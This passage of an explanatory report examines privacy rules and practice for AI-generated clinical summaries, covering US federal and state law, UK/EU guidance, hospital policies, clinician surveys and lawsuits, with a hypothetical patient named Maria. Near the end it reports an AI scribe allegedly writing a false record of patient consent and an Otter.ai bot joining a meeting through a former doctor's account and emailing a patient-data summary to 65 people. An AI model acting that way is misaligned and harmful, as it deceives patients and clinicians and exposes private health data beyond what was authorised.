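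The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper in August. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency is considering the "unique risks" and potential of generative AI for patient care. The FDA doesn't administer HIPAA's de-identification tests, so FDA approval of a summariser wouldn't show that its summaries had passed one.

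| HHS statement | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 de-identification guidance | Official guidance | What a released text may contain, with nothing on AI rewriting |
| OCR director's speech, April 2026 | Speech | Security and contracts |
| OCR's answer to the committee, April 2026 | Explanation of existing rules | All PHI, whatever the technology |
| Account of AI comments, June 2026 | Public event | Adoption, coordination and evaluation |
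| FDA paper, August 2026 | Request for comments | Risks and benefits in patient care |

### The delayed changes to the Security Rule

HIPAA's Security Rule requires covered entities and business associates to protect electronic PHI. HHS proposed extensive changes to it on 6 January 2025. The projected date for final action has moved from May 2026 to July 2027, according to *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that HHS has also moved the proposal from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and that such projected dates aren't fixed. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the current rule stays in effect in the meantime.

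The proposal would require a hospital to keep an inventory of its technology and a map of its network, update its risk analysis at least once a year, and test its defences regularly. Each business associate would have to verify in writing every 12 months that it had certain technical safeguards. The proposal would also make every detailed security measure mandatory. The current rule makes some of them "addressable", meaning an organisation can use an alternative if it documents why the standard measure isn't reasonable.

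Law firms describe the proposal's effect on AI somewhat differently. Bradley's *AI Meets HIPAA Security* explains that the inventory would have to identify AI tools that interact with electronic PHI. FBT Gibbons' *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Requires AI Governance* adds that the proposal covers electronic PHI in training data, prediction models and algorithm data. But McGuireWoods emphasises that OCR asked for more comments on AI instead of proposing new protections. These accounts are compatible because a general duty to list and assess technology can cover AI without separate AI rules.

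An inventory would help Maria's hospital find every place her details might go, including the agent's memory and the drug database it consults, but it wouldn't show whether the paraphrase still identifies her. The hospital also has no reason to wait until 2027 to assess its summariser, because the current Security Rule already requires a risk analysis.

### Whether HHS has addressed details that add up

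Weatherhead and colleagues knew of no HHS guidance or enforcement action on details that add up over a chatbot conversation, and OCR's recent statements don't contradict them. A technology-neutral rule applies to Maria's agent, but Goldstein's answer leaves open whether the hospital must judge the agent's messages separately or together.

The gap is narrower than that might suggest, because OCR could reasonably extend the 2012 guidance on combined details to seven messages about Maria. But it hasn't given hospitals a method for applying the guidance during a conversation, and Weatherhead and colleagues point out that doctors have no tools for this.

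A court case about websites may make OCR cautious about filling the gap. OCR had said in a bulletin on tracking software that HIPAA could apply when a hospital's website linked a visitor's IP address with a visit to a public page about a health condition. The American Hospital Association and others sued, and in June 2024 a federal court in Texas vacated that part of the bulletin. The court reasoned that a visit doesn't reveal whether the visitor has the condition, since people also look up illnesses for relatives or out of curiosity.

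The decision shows that hospitals may challenge guidance that treats a combination of details as PHI, and can win. It isn't a precedent for the messages about Maria, because those messages include an explicit diagnosis of Fabry disease.

OCR's enforcement has concentrated on more basic failures. Physicians Practice's *HHS OCR's continued enforcement under its Risk Analysis Initiative* (2026) describes a settlement announced on 5 March with MMG Fusion, a software company that receives PHI from health care providers. It was the twelfth settlement in a series about missing or inadequate risk analyses, and it followed a hacking breach that did not involve AI output. But an AI vendor that holds a hospital's charts has similar obligations, and OCR could bring the same kind of case against it.

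Weatherhead and colleagues also quote legal scholars who argued in 2023 that "chatbots cannot comply with HIPAA in any meaningful way". This claim is too broad because it ignores services covered by a business associate agreement, but it is a fair criticism of doctors' use of personal accounts.

### State laws on AI messages and records

Several states have gone further than HHS by passing binding rules on AI-generated text, but these rules mostly cover telling patients that AI was used and checking the text.

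Section 1339.75 of California's Health and Safety Code requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information to include a notice that AI generated the message and instructions for reaching a person. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. A doctor reviewing an AI explanation of a patient's kidney results, for example, would be checking whether it was correct, and would have no particular reason to consider whether a stranger could recognise the patient from it.

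Texas adopted a law in 2025 that covers practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record. Practitioners must tell patients they are using AI and follow the Texas Medical Board's standards when reviewing the records it creates. The law probably covers a summary that recommends a treatment for Maria's snakebite, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only condenses her chart. The law also requires covered entities to keep electronic health records physically in the United States, so the hospital's vendors must store them there too.

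An Illinois law passed in August 2025 restricts AI in therapy. A licensed therapist may use AI to help prepare notes, but if the software records or transcribes the session, the therapist must first explain its use in writing and get the client's consent. HIPAA has no equivalent rule for recording a session, so a hospital that trained its staff only on HIPAA could easily miss the Illinois requirement.

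Section 1798.148 of California's Civil Code also prohibits re-identifying data that has passed a HIPAA de-identification test, with some exceptions. If one of the parties to a sale or licence lives or does business in California, their contract must repeat the ban and forbid the buyer from passing the data to anyone who hasn't accepted similar restrictions. If Maria's hospital licenses its summaries to a Californian software company, the contract will need these terms.

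### What UK and European authorities have said

NHS England published guidance in April 2025 on "ambient scribes", tools that listen to a consultation and draft a note. The guidance distinguishes tools that only transcribe from those that also use generative AI for tasks such as summarising. According to the guidance, the generative tools are likely to qualify as medical devices. Organisations also need to assess clinical safety and carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to patients' privacy.

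This official statement addresses rewording, but it makes the distinction for safety reasons. A transcript can contain mistakes, but a summary also involves choosing what to leave out, and omitting Fabry disease from Maria's could affect her treatment. The guidance doesn't provide a test for whether the summary is anonymous, and it has little need for one because the note goes into an identifiable patient's chart.

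The Dutch data protection authority warned in August 2024 that using AI chatbots can cause data breaches. It had received a report that an employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules. The authority was concerned that the chatbot's provider could store the data, a concern that would apply whatever the chatbot did with the text.

In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB dealt more directly with output, saying that regulators shouldn't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The developer must show that the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from the model or obtaining it through prompts, even unintentionally, is insignificant. A hospital that shares a summariser in Europe after training it on its charts would need evidence of this, such as results from the memorisation tests that Ronaghi and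 colleagues used.

### What hospitals do

Hospitals commonly deal with chatbots by giving staff an approved one. *Protected Health Information*, an article by the software consultancy IntuitionLabs, reports that Mass General Brigham in Boston prohibits staff from entering PHI, or even de-identified data, into any language model outside an approved internal platform.

The ban on de-identified data goes further than HIPAA requires, but it usefully spares staff on a busy ward from having to judge whether a record is de-identified. A doctor who deletes a patient's name may wrongly believe that the rest is. The ban doesn't cover a summary that someone generates on the approved platform and then emails to a company, so the hospital would need a separate rule for releasing data.

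NYU Langone, the hospital system whose redacted notes Jiang and colleagues attacked, set up a private version of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service. Malhotra and colleagues described the project in 2025 in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. More than 1,000 employees applied for access in six months and used the service for tasks such as summarising, editing and data analysis. This demand suggests that many employees would otherwise have been tempted to use consumer tools.

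Tierney and colleagues reported in *NEJM Catalyst* in 2024 that 3,442 doctors at The Permanente Medical Group in Northern California had used an AI scribe to take notes in 303,266 patient visits over ten weeks. The tool transcribed the conversations without keeping the audio, and doctors edited the draft notes before using them.

Deleting audio leaves less sensitive material for someone to steal, but it makes errors harder to investigate. If Maria's note says that she has never reacted badly to antivenom and she remembers saying the opposite, the hospital has no recording to check. Morgan Lewis warns in its conference report that deletion can also raise questions about a duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, particularly if the hospital has made promises to patients about retention. A reasonable compromise is to keep the audio until the doctor has signed the note, then delete it on a fixed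 schedule unless a legal dispute requires keeping it.

At UC San Diego Health, AI drafts replies to patients' messages, and a doctor can edit the draft or start again. The hospital adds a notice that the reply was partly automated. Tai-Seale and colleagues found in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024 that doctors with access to the drafts spent 21.8% longer reading messages and wrote replies 17.9% longer. The time they spent replying didn't change significantly. Careful review evidently takes time, so a hospital that also wants reviewers to check for identifying details should allow more.

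Mayo Clinic's "Data Behind Glass" system lets outside companies develop and test algorithms on de-identified records inside an environment that Mayo controls, without taking copies away. This resembles the secure environments that Ford and colleagues consider low-risk, and it protects patients such as Maria better than a licence that allows a company to download the text.

| Institution | Published practice | What it mainly controls |
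|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham | No PHI or de-identified data in models outside the approved platform | Where staff send text |
| NYU Langone | Private AI service that employees apply to use | Where staff send text |
| Permanente Medical Group | Audio not kept; doctor edits the draft | Retention and accuracy |
| UC San Diego Health | Doctor reviews each reply; patient sees a notice | Accuracy and openness |
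| Mayo Clinic | Companies work on de-identified records without taking copies | What companies can do with the text |

None of these practices tests whether a reworded record identifies its patient. Mayo's comes closest to dealing with the problem, because it limits the harm if de-identification was imperfect.

Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises hospitals to define who owns the data, how long the vendor may keep it and whether the vendor may reuse it. It also sensibly advises against using PHI to train general-purpose models. But if the agreement lets the vendor de-identify PHI, the limits on training should mention de-identified text explicitly, because a ban on using PHI may not cover it. The lawyers at the HIPAA conference also suggested audit rights so the hospital can check what the vendor actually does.

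### Accreditation and professional guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals set up a body to oversee AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, monitor its performance and report safety problems. For data that hospitals share with outside companies, it recommends agreements that define permitted uses, keep the data shared to a minimum and prohibit re-identification.

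The Joint Commission has also offered a certification in the responsible use of health data since 2024. It covers how hospitals use de-identified records for purposes other than patient care, including how they de-identify the data, control access to it and inform patients. It is more relevant to Maria's paraphrase than most AI guidance because it deals with the released data. However, it relies on HIPAA's two tests, which are difficult to apply to prose.

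Professional bodies mostly address individual doctors. The Federation of State Medical Boards said in April 2024 that doctors remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI. A doctor who signs an inaccurate summary can't blame the software. The American Psychiatric Association advised its members in 2023 not to enter any patient data into generative AI systems such as ChatGPT. That advice is out of date as a general rule, because hospitals can now use services with business associate agreements, but it is still right for a psychiatrist with a personal account.

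### How many clinicians use unapproved tools

The best direct evidence on unapproved use comes from a survey of more than 500 US health care workers and administrators by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, which Weatherhead and colleagues cite. About 40% had come across unauthorised AI tools at work, and nearly 20% said they had used one. The second figure is probably too low, since some people won't admit to breaking their employer's rules. But the survey covered all kinds of AI tools, so it doesn't show how many people had entered patients' details into a chatbot.

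Other surveys measure use without establishing whether the employer had approved it:

- Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 British general practitioners for a 2024 paper in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*. One in five had used generative AI in clinical practice. Of those, 29% had used it to write documents after appointments.
- The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries in 2025. According to Weatherhead and colleagues, only 29% thought their institution was doing well at governing AI.
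- The American Medical Association surveyed doctors in 2026. Weatherhead and colleagues give the share using AI as 72%, while Paubox's *AI agents reaching into PHI* gives 81%. Either figure includes approved tools and administrative tasks.

The British result is the most useful for estimating how often doctors reword records with general-purpose tools. About 6% of those surveyed (20% of 29%) did so, at a time when few had an approved alternative. The share is probably higher now that the tools are better and more widely available, although more of that use may be authorised.

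A ban won't stop all use of unapproved tools, especially if the approved tool is slower than the one on a doctor's phone. Maria's hospital could ask staff anonymously which tools they use and why, then compare the answers with its network logs. If doctors are using a consumer chatbot to shorten discharge letters, providing an approved tool for that task will probably help more than another reminder about HIPAA.

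### Lawsuits and enforcement

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' charts for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about harmful uses of its products. The case concerned the accuracy of AI summaries rather than privacy, but a vendor that advertises its summaries as "fully anonymous" without evidence could face a similar claim of misleading advertising.

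In a proposed class action filed against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025, the plaintiff alleges that Sharp used an AI scribe from the company Abridge to record his appointment without his consent, and that his medical note falsely said he had agreed. If the allegations are true, the software wrote a false statement about consent and a clinician approved it, which is a good reason to record consent separately instead of letting the scribe write it into the note.

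An incident in Ontario shows that a summary can reach the wrong people without anyone intending to share it. In September 2024, a note-taking tool from Otter.ai joined a hospital's online meeting about liver patients through the account of a doctor who had left the previous year. It then emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to 65 people, including 12 who no longer worked at the hospital. The hospital reported the breach to the province's privacy commissioner and blocked such tools. The commissioner's office recommended further steps, including better control over who can join meetings. Removing patients' names from the summary might have reduced the harm, but many recipients were colleagues who could have recognised the cases anyway.

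The most relevant lawsuit over de-identified notes is *Dinerstein v. Google*. The University of Chicago had given Google several years of patients' records for research on predicting medical outcomes. The records included de-identified free-text notes and the dates of visits. In return, the university received a licence to use the models Google developed. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, argued that Google could identify him by combining the dates with location data from his phone.

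A federal court dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because Dinerstein hadn't shown an injury that would let him sue. He hadn't alleged that Google had tried to identify anyone, and the university's agreement with the company prohibited it. The appeals court didn't decide whether the notes were properly de-identified. Patients also can't sue under HIPAA itself, so someone in Maria's position would probably need evidence that a company had identified her, or at least tried to, before a federal court would consider whether her summary should have been released.
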